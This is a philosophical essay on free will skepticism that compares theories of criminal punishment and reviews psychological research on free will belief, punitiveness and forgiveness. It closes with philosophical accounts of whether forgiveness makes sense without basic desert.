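Suppose Marcus breaks into a house and beats the owner so badly that she spends a month in hospital. Suppose also that retributivists agree he deserves eight years in prison, and that researchers have found that three years deter nearly everyone whom prison can deter from this crime. Psychologists expect that he will be safe to release after five years of treatment, and that nothing milder than detention would protect people before then. Legislators who think like Dennett have weighed all this for a typical case and set a fixed penalty of four years.

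The table also gives two variations. In one, an accident soon after the crime leaves Marcus unable to hurt anyone. In the other, treatment fails and he remains dangerous for twenty years.

| Basis of the sentence | Safe after 5 years | No longer dangerous | Dangerous for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert (retributivism) | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Deterring others | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
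| Fixed rules (Dennett) | 4 years | 4 years, or less with a pardon | 4 years |
| Danger (Caruso) | 5 years | None | 20 years |
| Danger, with limited deterrence (Pereboom) | 5 years | A fine or a few months | 20 years |

In the ordinary case, a judge who held any of these theories would keep Marcus in prison for at least three years. His being there in the second year would not show which theory the judge held, though whether he was in a classroom or a bare cell might suggest it. The sentences differ most in the two variations. Few people would apply the first three rows strictly to a man who was still dangerous. A retributivist might detain him after eight years on other grounds, but would then have the same trouble with predictions as Caruso.

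The effect on the prison population depends on how many offenders are of each kind. Suppose that a hundred men commit this crime, and that when sentenced, thirty are no longer dangerous, sixty will be safe after five years and ten will remain dangerous for twenty. Judges who sentence by desert impose 800 years in total, while those who sentence by danger impose 60 × 5 + 10 × 20 = 500. But if only forty men will be safe after five years and thirty will remain dangerous for twenty, sentencing by danger gives 40 × 5 + 30 × 20 = 800 years, so giving up desert does not reduce imprisonment.

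### Whether retributive punishment is wrong

Stephen Morris, who devised the divine judge test with Caruso, supports the quarantine model but thinks its defenders argue for it badly. In *The Non-Moral Basis for Eliminating Retributivism* (2023), he agrees that retributive punishment has no moral justification if nobody has free will. But he denies that this makes it morally wrong, since it could be morally neutral.

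Morris's main argument is that Pereboom must treat the ordinary meanings of "free will" and "wrong" consistently. The philosopher Manuel Vargas wants to keep the term "free will" but drop the parts of its ordinary meaning that don't match anything in the world. Pereboom objects that this strays too far from what people mean by it. Morris replies that people also connect moral wrongness with desert, and cites experiments in which people who made more judgments of wrongness also had a stronger desire to blame. So if Pereboom must respect ordinary meanings, he has to give up wrongness along with free will, and then he can't call retributive punishment wrong. He could avoid this by revising the meaning of "wrong", but then he would have to let Vargas revise the meaning of "free will".

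The argument needs both ideas to depend equally on desert, and they don't seem to. Pereboom's example of a killer with a brain disease shows that people can condemn an act without blaming anyone for it. Morris's gap between "unjustified" and "wrong" is also narrow in this case. Most people think it is wrong to lock a man up for years without a good reason, so once the reasons are gone, little more is needed to condemn his imprisonment.

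Morris prefers to appeal to self-interest and empathy. He wants to live in a society with less crime, and he feels for prisoners as well as victims. He reports that about 66 percent of American prisoners reoffend within three years of release, compared with about 20 percent in Norway. The Norwegian rate, he says, was 60 to 70 percent before the country's prisons shifted from revenge to rehabilitation. These figures are hard to compare because countries define reoffending differently and measure it over different periods. The appeal to empathy also gives no reason to someone who feels nothing for prisoners and would happily pay for their suffering, whereas a moral argument applies to him too.

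### Which practices would go

Without basic desert, the death penalty would be very hard to defend, because a state can use milder means to stop a killer in custody from killing again. Governments would also have to release people serving life sentences once they were no longer dangerous, though deterrence might justify a short term. Caruso describes American "supermax" prisons that keep people alone in windowless cells for 23 or 24 hours a day, sometimes for decades. A state could hold someone this way only if nothing milder would protect others. Pereboom and Caruso would also use monitoring or fines for many minor crimes, and they think their view fits well with decriminalising recreational drugs. Trials, fines, driving bans and the detention of violent people would remain.

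Believers in desert can want some of these reforms too, but Caruso uses national figures to argue that the belief makes punishment harsher in practice. In about 2013, the United States had more than 700 prisoners per 100,000 people, while Norway, Sweden and Finland had around 70. He also cites a 2014 survey in which 57 percent of Americans denied that forces outside our control determine success in life, compared with 31 percent of Germans. But belief in personal responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because 55 percent of people in the United Kingdom gave the same answer as the American majority, and the United Kingdom imprisons a far smaller share of its people than the United States.

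How much punishment would shrink depends partly on what deters people. Mark Kleiman argues that short sentences often deter well, especially when offenders expect to get caught. If eight years in prison would deter almost nobody from Marcus's crime whom three years would not, only desert or danger could justify the last five years of his sentence. If long sentences do deter more people, Bentham would keep them, while Pereboom would still refuse to take so much of one man's life to deter others.

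How much punishment would change also depends on how long offenders stay dangerous, how accurately anyone can judge that, and how much treatment helps. Researchers could learn a good deal by assigning prisoners to treatment at random and following them for years after release. It would be much harder to find out what happens to the murder rate when murderers who are no longer dangerous serve only a few months, because few governments would try such short sentences.

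## Evidence on free will belief, punishment and forgiveness

Skeptics hope that people would become less vengeful, and perhaps more forgiving, if they stopped believing in free will. Psychologists have tested this idea in two ways. In surveys, they ask people how strongly they believe in free will and how harshly they would treat wrongdoers, and check whether the answers are correlated. In experiments, they try to weaken the belief in a randomly chosen group, usually with a page or two of reading, and compare that group with the other participants. Unlike a survey, a good experiment can show whether the belief makes people harsher.

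### Sentencing a man who is no longer dangerous

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, reported one survey and three attempts to change people's minds. In the survey, 244 Americans read short descriptions of retribution and of punishment that aims at some benefit, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, and rated how much each should matter. People whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger were 0.24 standard deviations more in favour of retribution. Belief in free will had almost no association with support for punishment that aims at a benefit (−0.02). After controlling for age, gender, education, religion and politics, the association with retribution fell to 0.16 but was still statistically significant.

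In the second study, 46 students read either Francis Crick's attack on free will, which Vohs and Schooler had used in their cheating research, or a passage by Crick on another subject. They then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten someone to death. He was in much the same position as Marcus after his accident. A two-year treatment would almost certainly prevent him from offending again, and the lawyers on both sides agreed that holding him longer would deter nobody, so the only reason left for more prison was that he deserved it. The students chose a sentence on a seven-step scale from no prison after treatment to life without parole. Those who had read the attack on free will chose 2.91 on average, or roughly five years, while the others chose 3.96, or roughly ten. The gap was 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large for such a short text.

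The third study used a subtler method, giving 88 students popular-science articles that did not mention free will. Some read about brain activity that comes before conscious decisions, and others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who had read about the brain gave the same killer a lighter sentence (3.10 against 3.83, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations) and blamed him a little less (5.48 against 6.03 out of seven).

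For the fourth study, Shariff and colleagues questioned 34 students at the beginning and end of a ten-week neuroscience course. The average sentence they recommended fell from 3.41 to 2.91. Among geography students, it fell from 3.32 to 3.08, a change small enough to be chance. The difference between the two changes was far from significant (p = .64), so the study does not show that neuroscience reduced sentences more than geography did. The neuroscience students who thought they had learned most about the brain reduced their sentences most, but their grades made no difference.

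Only the survey asked about useful punishment, though these studies are often cited together as showing that a mechanical picture of people weakens the wish for retribution without reducing support for useful punishment. The juror's story was written so that punishment would serve no useful purpose, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the students would also have been more lenient toward a killer who was still dangerous. Pereboom and Caruso would welcome a weaker wish for retribution, but not leniency toward a dangerous killer. The samples were also small, with about 23 people in each group. Only a large difference can reach significance in groups of that size, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true difference.

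### The life history of an office bully

Tom Clark predicted that anger cools when people see what made a wrongdoer the way he is. The psychologists Michael Gill and Stephanie Cerce tested something close to this in 2017 by telling people about the difficult past of an office bully. When this led people to think that he had had little control over what he became, they were less inclined to punish him (described in Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026, *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*).

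According to an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), the theory behind the study is that people use two ideas of free will when they blame someone. Freedom of action is the power to choose between different acts at the time. Control of self-formation is a say in becoming the sort of person one is. A sad life story can reduce blame by making someone seem to have had less control of self-formation, even if they seem to have had just as much freedom of action. For example, Ben can think that Anna was perfectly free to drive to his house that morning and still be less angry because she never chose to grow up among people who broke their word.

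This gives some support to Clark and Pereboom, since it suggests that ordinary blame depends partly on whether a person is the source of his own character. But the participants were mostly American online workers judging a man they would never meet. They may also have felt sorry for him without drawing any conclusion about his freedom.

*This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* (Monroe, Brady and Malle, 2016) reports four studies. Weakening people's general belief in free will did not change their moral judgments, but those judgments did depend on whether they thought a particular person had a choice. Ben's anger may therefore depend more on whether he thinks Anna had a choice than on whether he believes people in general have free will.

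### What 145 experiments add up to

Oliver Genschow and colleagues pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in the meta-analysis mentioned earlier in connection with cheating. They tested whether the experiments changed what people believe about free will, and whether any such change affected anything else.

Messages against free will do seem to weaken belief in it, at least for a while. People who received them believed in free will less than the comparison groups did, by 0.29 standard deviations, and believed in determinism more, by 0.17. These are small shifts. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had received the message would have the weaker belief in free will about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

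The evidence for any further effect is much weaker. Nine experiments measured punishment, including two by Shariff and colleagues. On average, the messages reduced it by 0.15 standard deviations, but the margin of error ranged from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. The average reduction was 0.23 in published experiments and 0.10 in unpublished ones, and smaller experiments tended to find larger effects. This pattern would be expected if researchers published only the experiments that found an effect. Standard corrections for this reduced the estimate to zero, though they are unreliable with so few experiments.

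The results for antisocial behaviour were similar. Across 23 experiments, messages against free will seemed to make people behave worse by 0.33 standard deviations, but the corrections removed the whole effect. So both Smilansky's fear and the skeptics' hope lose most of their experimental support, though the researchers added that they had not ruled out an effect.

### The limits of reading passages

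Nearly everything known from experiments in this area depends on brief messages, and some kinds work better than others:

| What participants received | Experiments | Fall in belief in free will (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| A text | 58 | 0.18 |
| Statements to think about | 35 | 0.29 |
| A video | 12 | 0.41 |
| A text and statements | 8 | 0.79 |

The last two rows overstate the methods' effect. In those experiments, the comparison group always received messages in favour of free will, so part of the gap may come from a rise in that group's belief. Across all the experiments, the gap was 0.42 when the comparison group received those messages and 0.18 when it received neutral ones.

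The change also fades quickly. It was 0.38 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.21 when participants did another task first. The messages weakened belief in a non-physical soul at least as much as belief in free will. They also strengthened belief in fate, which is the confusion between determinism and fatalism that philosophers warn against. If readers then treat a criminal more leniently, it is hard to say which of these beliefs was responsible.

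A worse problem is that these texts may not change beliefs for long. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, tested how long the effect of a short text lasts. In their first two experiments, readers still reported weaker beliefs the next day, and in the second experiment a week later too. In the third, the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the reading session, and the lasting effect disappeared. Some people had probably been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Reading a page of Crick may therefore be a poor model of losing one's belief in free will, which presumably takes most people who lose it much longer than ten minutes.

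### Professional judges

Shariff and colleagues suggested that neuroscience might make judges and jurors more lenient. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues tested this on 87 German judges in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*. About half read a passage in which Crick argues against free will, and the rest read a neutral passage from the same book. The judges then recommended sentences for ten crimes, such as a contract killing and a death in a car accident. The researchers had written the case descriptions with a judge's help.

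Participants who read Crick scored 0.56 standard deviations lower than the other group on an overall index of belief in free will. But they recommended an average of 110 months in prison, compared with 115 in the other group. That difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation and could easily be due to chance (p = .54).

The study doesn't really show how judges would sentence if they stopped believing in free will, because their answers to the questions about free will itself hardly changed (3.89 against 3.98). The index combined those questions with others about determinism and the soul, and most of the change was in what the judges believed about the soul. This may be a simpler explanation of the result than the obvious one, that judges follow legal rules and earlier sentences whatever they think about metaphysics.

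The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The researchers had planned it to detect an effect as large as the one Shariff and colleagues had found, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by only 2.6 to 1. Judges who had read the attack on free will said they had given more weight to retribution than to deterrence, while the others showed no clear preference. If that difference is not due to chance, it is the opposite of what skeptics would expect.

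### Surveys across countries

Surveys reach far more people than experiments do, and they measure beliefs that people have held for years. *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) used World Values Survey answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries. People who believed more in free will were more likely to agree that severe punishment of criminals is essential to democracy. The link was about as strong in countries with corrupt governments as in countries with honest ones.

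The association was also small. A difference of two standard deviations in belief in free will went with 0.26 points more support for severe punishment on a ten-point scale. The measure of belief was crude. It averaged the answers to two questions, which were only weakly related. One asked how much freedom and control people felt they had over their own lives, and the other asked whether people shape their own fate. Someone who feels trapped in a bad job might score low on the first question and still be sure that criminals have free will.

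Walton, Kirkland and Bastian published the newest survey in July 2026. They used a better measure and asked 8,917 adults in 44 countries about ordinary life instead of crime. Participants rated five statements, such as "People have complete free will", from one to five. They also read ten short confessions of everyday wrongs. In one, a car rental customer keeps change that he knows is too much. In another, a driver dents a parked car and leaves without a note. After each confession, participants rated from one to seven how much the person deserved punishment.

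Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave punishment ratings 0.11 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.13), after adjusting for age, gender, religion and politics. With so many participants, there is little doubt that the link exists, but it is small. Punishment ratings typically varied by 1.12 points from person to person, about ten times as much. The importance people gave to religion predicted their ratings better, at 0.18 points.

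Countries with higher average belief in free will were also harsher, by 0.24 points per standard deviation. This result is less secure because people in different countries seem to have used the scales differently. The researchers found no link between a country's average belief and its support for the death penalty (p = .385), but they had death penalty figures for only 38 countries. Martin and colleagues had asked about severe punishment in general, though the researchers describe that earlier finding as being about the death penalty and present their own result as a failure to extend it.

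The question about desert makes this survey more relevant than most to the philosophical dispute. But it doesn't isolate basic desert, since someone may say that a careless driver deserves a fine because fines make people careful. It also doesn't separate libertarian free will from the kind compatibilists believe in.

Neither survey can show the direction of influence, and wanting to punish may strengthen belief in free will. BioEdge (2025) describes a study in which university students expressed more belief in free will and wanted harsher penalties after learning that classmates had used cheat sheets. People who are already angry may insist on free will because it justifies their anger, much as Waller and Caruso suspect. If so, arguments against free will might remove the justification without removing most of the anger.

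### Experiments on forgiveness

Much less research deals with forgiveness. The review *Believing versus disbelieving in free will* links strong belief in free will with less forgiveness, but also with more satisfaction in life and less stress. A questionnaire about forgiveness can fail to separate deciding to treat the offender decently from no longer feeling angry. Ben might be polite to Anna for months while still furious, or stop being angry and never get round to ringing her.

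The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that Aaron Walton, Stefan Bode and Brock Bastian published in 2026. In the first, 260 people in a laboratory wrote about a time when they had hurt someone and regretted it. They then read arguments for either determinism or free will, and rated how ashamed or self-forgiving they felt about it. According to the University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs*, the determinism group was more self-forgiving than the free will group by 0.36 standard deviations (p = .004). This means that a randomly chosen member of the determinism group would be more self-forgiving than a randomly chosen member of the free will group about 60% of the time.

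In Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn’t exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*, Walton describes the second experiment, in which 262 people wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. Participants who had read that free will does not exist forgave the person more and hated them significantly less, although Walton doesn't give the size of either difference. They still agreed that the person was responsible and at fault, and that people should try not to cause harm. People in the first experiment said the same about themselves. The wrongs were real, and nearly all were fairly minor, comparable to Anna's broken promise.

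If this holds up, people gave up some hatred and kept their demand for better behaviour, which is close to what Pereboom hopes for and to what Honderich called affirmation. But the comparison group in the first experiment read arguments for free will, so perhaps that text made people harder on themselves and determinism made nobody more forgiving. Participants who rated their own hatred just after reading an attack on free will could also have guessed what the researchers expected. Ratings of responsibility did not fall significantly, but that doesn't prove they stayed the same.

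Walton also has a stake in his research, as Nadelhoffer did in the cheating studies. In the University of Melbourne's *Unravelling the illusion*, he said that the illusory nature of libertarian free will is "the most important idea in the world". Many good researchers care about their subject, but his commitment is a reason to want other laboratories to repeat the work, preferably including some that expect the opposite result.

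Self-forgiveness is also not always welcome. Walton acknowledges that too much of it could give people less reason to change. If Anna felt better about the lake after reading the arguments for determinism, Ben might not see that as a good thing.

### Why forgiveness might rise when punishment does not fall

The surveys link belief in free will with harshness, and challenging that belief made people gentler in the forgiveness experiments, but the meta-analysis found no reliable effect on punishment. This apparent inconsistency arises partly because the meta-analysis stopped collecting studies in 2019 and none of the published experiments it lists measured forgiveness. It therefore doesn't contradict Walton's results, though it is a reason to expect the first reports of any effect to be too large.

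The messages' weak effect on belief explains more. Suppose the link in the 44-country survey is entirely causal, so raising belief by one standard deviation raises punitiveness by 0.11 points. A message that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations should then lower punitiveness by 0.29 × 0.11, or about 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting so small a difference. No experiment has been nearly that large, so the belief could influence punishment in a way that all of them were too small to detect.

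By the same arithmetic, the striking results are hard to explain through changes in belief alone. Crick's passage usually lowers belief in free will by about 0.17 standard deviations, yet in the second study by Shariff and colleagues it reduced sentences by 0.82 standard deviations. If it worked only by weakening belief, a drop of one standard deviation in belief would have to reduce punishment by nearly five, which is absurd. The self-forgiveness result is less extreme, but even if Walton's arguments changed belief by 0.79, as much as the strongest methods do, each standard deviation of belief would have to change self-forgiveness by almost half a standard deviation, several times the link found in the survey. Questionnaires are imprecise, so the true link may be stronger than the one measured, but probably not by that much.

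So either chance and selective publication have inflated these effects, or the texts do something besides weakening general belief in free will. The second explanation is quite plausible for forgiveness. Participants read that actions have causes beyond a person's control just after writing about someone who had hurt them. This may have led them to wonder what had made that person act so badly, as the bully's life story did for the people who judged him. Wondering about this could soften their anger, temporarily or permanently, without changing their opinion about free will.

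Feelings may also be easier to change than actions. A participant who says she feels more forgiving risks nothing, while a judge who shortens a sentence has to defend it to a higher court. The meta-analysis cites research in which interventions changed people's behaviour only about half as much as their intentions. This explanation is limited, because most of the punishment experiments also asked for opinions about imaginary criminals. But it suggests we shouldn't assume that the people in Walton's second experiment later reconciled with anyone.

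### What study would settle it

A better experiment would have to change belief in free will properly, then wait before measuring the effects. Mishra, Prescott and Logan (2026), in *Meditation, free-will beliefs, and sentencing attitudes*, tested an intervention that lasted longer than a reading passage, though it was not an argument about free will. Thirty lawyers and advanced law trainees in India, including some serving magistrates, practised breathing meditation every day for four weeks. Their belief in free will fell, and the average prison term they recommended in four imaginary cases dropped from 3.6 years to 2.8. However, the study had no control group, and participants improved on all 21 measures, from anxiety to moral values, which suggests that they knew what the researchers hoped to see.

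A convincing study could recruit people whom a friend or relative had recently wronged and randomly assign them to one of three courses, each lasting several weeks. One would teach the case against free will, including what Pereboom says about holding people answerable. Another would teach the compatibilist case, and the third would cover an unrelated subject, such as the history of medicine. Skeptics and compatibilists would design the study together and register their predictions in advance. With about 400 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

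Six months later, a different team would measure belief in free will in a seemingly unrelated survey, to keep participants from simply repeating what the course had taught. The researchers would also ask the friend or relative whether the quarrel was over, since that person's answer would be better evidence than a questionnaire about feelings. To test the claim about useful punishment, they could ask each participant to sentence two equally guilty offenders, one harmless and one still dangerous. If skeptics are right, the course against free will should shorten the harmless offender's sentence without changing the dangerous offender's.

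Half of each group could also spend an hour learning what had shaped the person who hurt them. This would help separate the effect of the general belief from the effect of knowing that person's history. If the hour increased forgiveness more than the weeks of philosophy did, Ben would do better to ask Anna about her parents than to read another book about determinism.

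## Whether forgiveness makes sense if no one deserves blame

In Walton's second experiment, people who had just read that free will does not exist were more forgiving of someone who had hurt them. If what they read was true, it is not obvious that they had anything to forgive, because people normally ask forgiveness for things they are to blame for. If Anna doesn't deserve blame for going to the lake, Ben may have nothing to forgive her for.

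### What forgiving is not

Ben could stop being angry with Anna without forgiving her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* distinguishes forgiving from justifying and excusing. If Anna had a justification, she did nothing wrong, like someone who seems to steal a pear from a fruit stand but turns out to own the stand. If she had a full excuse, she did something wrong but wasn't to blame, perhaps because a friend told her that Ben no longer needed the lift. Either way, Ben would normally have nothing to forgive.

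He would condone what she did if he decided that leaving a friend stranded isn't so bad, or if he still disapproved but chose to overlook it. Someone who forgives still thinks the act was wrong and is prepared to blame the person for it, but forgoes the blame. Forgiving also differs from pardoning, since a president can pardon a crime against strangers but normally only the victim can forgive it. Nor is forgiving the same as reconciling. A woman may forgive a violent husband and still leave him, and two colleagues may work together politely for years without forgiving each other.

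Letting go is harder to tell apart from forgiving, because a person who lets go of a grievance still thinks the other person was to blame. Nelkin (2023), in *Forgiveness and Letting Go*, proposes that letting go means deciding not to press a complaint, whereas forgiving means giving it up. Her example is a woman whose friend keeps rescheduling at the last minute. If the woman has only let this go, and the friend does it again on the day of an immigration appointment, she can fairly want an apology for all the earlier times too. If she had forgiven those, the friend could fairly object to being asked. It also makes sense to let something go for a month while looking after a sick child, but it would be odd to forgive someone for a month.

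### The argument that there is nothing to forgive

These distinctions suggest that Ben can forgive Anna only if he has a complaint against her and she was to blame. Free will skeptics therefore face the following argument:

1. Ben can forgive Anna only for something that she was to blame for.
2. Anna was to blame for something only if she deserves blame for it in the basic sense.
3. No one deserves blame for anything in the basic sense.
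4. Therefore, Ben can't forgive Anna for anything.

The same goes for everyone else, so if the argument is sound, nobody has ever forgiven anyone. People who believe in basic desert can deny premise 3, but a skeptic has to deny premise 1 or 2. Premise 2 looks vulnerable, because "Anna was to blame" may mean only that she knowingly did wrong and has to answer for it. But the skeptic then has to show that blame in this weaker sense leaves Ben with something to forgive.

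Suppose Anna finally rings Ben and tells him that she remembered the appointment but went to the lake because she felt like it, and that it was a rotten way to treat him. She adds that in her family a promise only held until something better came up, and that she had never noticed how much of this attitude she had picked up. She doesn't offer this as an excuse. She is sorry, and she asks him to forgive her. Can Ben forgive her if he believes that the causes she describes settled what she did?

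### Giving up resentment

On the standard view, Ben forgives Anna by overcoming his resentment of her. In *Articulate forgiveness and normative constraints* (2015), Warmke complains that people who hold this view rarely explain what resentment is or how anyone overcomes it. He makes an exception for Hieronymi's *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001).

Hieronymi points out that Ben would not forgive Anna by taking a pill that removed his resentment. To forgive her, he has to change his mind about something while still believing that what she did was seriously wrong, that he can expect better of her, and that nobody ought to treat him like that. People who try to forgive often give up one of these beliefs. If Ben tells himself that you can't expect any better from someone with parents like Anna's, he has lowered his opinion of her instead of forgiving her. If he tells himself that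 he has let people down too and is in no position to complain, he has given up his claim to decent treatment.

That seems to leave nothing for him to change his mind about. Hieronymi answers that Anna, by going to the lake, in effect claimed that it was all right to treat Ben that way. Until someone takes that claim back, it remains a threat to him, and his resentment is a protest against it. Anna's apology takes it back, so Ben can keep all his beliefs about the wrong and still have less to protest against. Later events often change what an earlier act means. A woman whose husband has left her may see his wedding vows differently, even if she still believes he meant them at the time.

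In Hieronymi's view, what an act means depends partly on how other people take it, so Anna cannot close the matter alone. By apologising, she joins Ben in rejecting what she did, but he still has to accept that the matter is closed.

A skeptic can use much of this account to deny premise 2. Resentment, as Hieronymi describes it, need not include any wish for Anna to suffer, and Hieronymi takes no position on whether wrongdoers deserve punishment. Anna does have to be responsible, but this could mean that her opinion of Ben matters and that he can hold her to ordinary standards. She could be responsible in that way without deserving to suffer.

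Hieronymi warns, however, that someone who comes to see a criminal as the product of his history may go on resenting him while no longer taking the resentment quite seriously. She calls this ironic detachment and denies that it is forgiveness, because the criminal no longer counts as straightforwardly responsible. Ben would be in this position if he heard about Anna's childhood and concluded that she wasn't answerable for what she did. He can avoid it if he thinks that her parents' influence explains why she treated him as she did, and that she has now taken it back.

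Hieronymi also distinguishes forgiving from the compassion that Caruso hopes skepticism will encourage. She imagines a wife whose unfaithful husband won't admit that he did anything wrong. The wife understands his motives, and it pains her to see the damage he has done to his life. But she can't forgive him yet, because dropping her anger now would mean condoning what he did, giving up on him or discounting herself. Hieronymi calls her compassion a readiness to forgive. If this is right, a person who reads about the causes of behaviour and feels sorry for whoever hurt him may be closer to forgiving without having forgiven.

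Warmke objects that Hieronymi gives people too little control over forgiving. When a camper sees a bear wander off, he stops thinking of it as a threat and his fear fades without his deciding anything. If Anna's apology affects Ben in the same way, forgiving her is something that happens to him, whereas most people think of forgiving as something they do. The objection is fair, but part of forgiving may be outside our control. People who sincerely decide to forgive are often still angry the next morning. Pereboom and Nelkin focus on the decision to forgive.

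### Giving up protest

Pereboom can't adopt the standard view as it stands, because he hopes that people will stop resenting each other, and they would then have no resentment to overcome. Hieronymi explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Pereboom instead treats forgiving as renouncing moral protest, his replacement for moral anger. Ben protests so that Anna will see what was wrong with leaving him stranded and become more reliable. When she apologises, he can renounce the protest and still hold that she knowingly wronged him. This requires her to be answerable, but she needn't deserve blame in the basic sense, so Pereboom can reject premise 2.

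Hieronymi notes that people can renounce something voluntarily, so this account gives Ben the control Warmke wants him to have. She adds that if Ben's attitude is not under his control, he will still need the right kind of reason to change it.

A more serious difficulty is that protest has a purpose. Once Anna has understood what she did and resolved to change, Ben has most of what he was protesting for. If he stops then, he is like a campaigner who stops protesting because the council has agreed to keep the library open, and we wouldn't say she has forgiven the council. The dead are a harder case, because a man can't reform his dead father and so seems to have little protest to give up. Yet many people think they have forgiven a parent who died.

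Pereboom can answer part of this, because on Nelkin's description of his view, Ben renounces future protest. If Anna is late for lunch next spring, he won't bring up the hospital, even though reminding her might do some good. He can also forgive her before he is sure she has changed. In both cases he gives up something he could still have used. This answer doesn't help much with the dead father, and Pereboom may have to say that the son has made peace with the past.

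### Cancelling a debt

According to Nelkin, someone who steals a bicycle owes the owner a bicycle and also something for the wrong itself, such as an apology or some effort to make up for it. On her account, forgiving the wrongdoer means releasing him from this second debt. If the hospital charged Ben for the missed appointment, he could forgive Anna and still expect her to pay him back.

The account explains why Ben can't forgive Anna while still demanding that she make it up to him. It also allows him to forgive her before she apologises, as parents often forgive children who never do. He could even forgive her silently, cancelling her debt without telling her. Nelkin compares this to a case from Massimo Renzo, who imagines seeing his son about to steal his money and silently consenting. The son then isn't stealing, though the son doesn't know it.

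One puzzle is what Ben has left to forgive if Anna makes full amends. Nelkin has compared such a wrongdoer with a prisoner who has served her sentence but still awaits her official release. The comparison suits Anna's apology quite well. After admitting the wrong, and perhaps also driving Ben to his new appointment, she may still feel that she owes him something until he tells her that she doesn't.

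Nelkin thinks people owe this second debt only for wrongs they were culpable for, so she accepts premise 1. A skeptic can also accept premise 1 but reject premise 2, because owing an apology is different from deserving to suffer. Anna may owe Ben an apology simply because she knew what she was doing and had no ordinary excuse.

Pereboom, however, would have trouble using this account, because a debt is an obligation and he concedes that people may have no obligations if determinism is true. On his view, if Anna can't bring herself to apologise, she doesn't owe Ben an apology. A skeptic who explains forgiveness as cancelling a debt has to either rely on the everyday sense in which Anna could have come or accept Waller's view that people can owe what they are unable to give.

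In an earlier paper, *Freedom and Forgiveness* (2013), Nelkin holds that we can forgive someone while understanding what caused the act, and she suggests that this can help us see whether freedom is compatible with determinism. A compatibilist could turn this suggestion into an argument against skeptics. Ben can forgive Anna while fully understanding why she went to the lake. If he can forgive only what she was to blame for, then a full explanation of her choice doesn't show that she was blameless. Skeptics can accept this if "to blame" means answerable. To establish basic desert, the compatibilist would have to show that Ben can't forgive Anna without thinking that she deserved to suffer, and Nelkin's account of debts doesn't require him to think that.

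### Forgiving someone who was not to blame

Premise 1 has a critic too. Gamlund (2009), in *A Change of Heart*, argues that people sometimes have something to forgive even when the other person had a justification or a partial excuse. He adapts a case from Michael Walzer, in which a politician authorises the torture of a suspected terrorist's innocent wife to make the terrorist reveal where he has hidden a nuclear bomb. Even if the politician was right to do this, and the woman later agrees, he knowingly set aside his duty not to harm her, and she suffered for other people's safety. Gamlund thinks that a duty still matters morally when it is outweighed, so the politician should apologise and the woman has something to forgive.

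His example of a partial excuse is a driver rushing home because he has just heard that his daughter has died in a fall. He is so distressed that he fails to see a girl in time to stop, and he kills her. When her family learn why, they may find it easier to forgive him. Anna's childhood could also be a partial excuse if it made promises harder for her to keep. Ben might then excuse part of what she did and forgive the rest. Nelkin mentions an unpublished study in which ordinary people often saw both excuse and forgiveness in a single case.

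These cases help skeptics less than they might hope. Gamlund agrees with the standard view that when a careful driver skids on ice he could not have predicted and kills a child, her family have nothing to forgive. If near-determinism made everyone as blameless as that driver, Gamlund's argument would not show that Ben has anything to forgive. Gamlund also keeps some blame in the politician's case. He insists that the politician owes more than an expression of regret, because the politician acted intentionally and there is therefore "some element of culpability" in what he did. But the torture case shows that a person can knowingly wrong someone, and give her grounds for complaint, without deserving to suffer for it. A skeptic could say the same about Anna, though her reason for acting was much worse than the politician's.

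Gamlund goes further on forgiving oneself. The driver who skidded on the ice will probably feel guilty whatever anyone tells him and keep wondering whether he could have done something differently, and Gamlund thinks this gives him something to forgive himself for. Margaret Holmgren had argued in 1998 that people get rid of unfounded guilt by recognising that they did nothing wrong, whereas they forgive themselves by facing up to a wrong they really did. Her distinction seems right, and it suggests that the driver has nothing to forgive himself for. Anna does, because she was wrong to leave Ben waiting. She could stop punishing herself because she no longer believes that she deserves to suffer, while still admitting that what she did was wrong.

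### Whether forgiving requires free will

Lucy Allais argues in *Freedom and Forgiveness* that forgiving is more generous than Hieronymi's account implies. If Anna's apology removes Ben's reason for resenting her, he only gives her what she is due when he stops. Allais thinks what Anna did entitles Ben to resent her but does not oblige him to. In forgiving her, he comes to see her as better than her act suggests, and he may do this even if she never apologises.

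It is hard to explain how this can be reasonable when Ben has no new evidence about Anna. Allais argues that Ben can't explain it if he thinks of Anna's choices as the effects of her beliefs and desires. His opinion of her should then follow the evidence about what those beliefs and desires are like, as his opinion of a clock follows its record of keeping time. He would be irrational to think better of her without new evidence, and if he had new evidence he would only be updating his opinion. To forgive her, he has to see her as more than the sum of her psychological states, with a continuing ability to choose well that those states don't determine. He can then be hopeful about her without ignoring the facts, because she can be better than what she did.

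Allais uses an argument from Immanuel Kant that people are entitled to see one another in this way. As she reads him, every event that science can investigate has a determining cause, but nobody is entitled to say that science can investigate everything that exists. Choices may therefore involve a second kind of causation, though nobody can prove this or explain how it would work. On this view, determinism doesn't establish premise 3, because nobody knows that determinism is true of everything.

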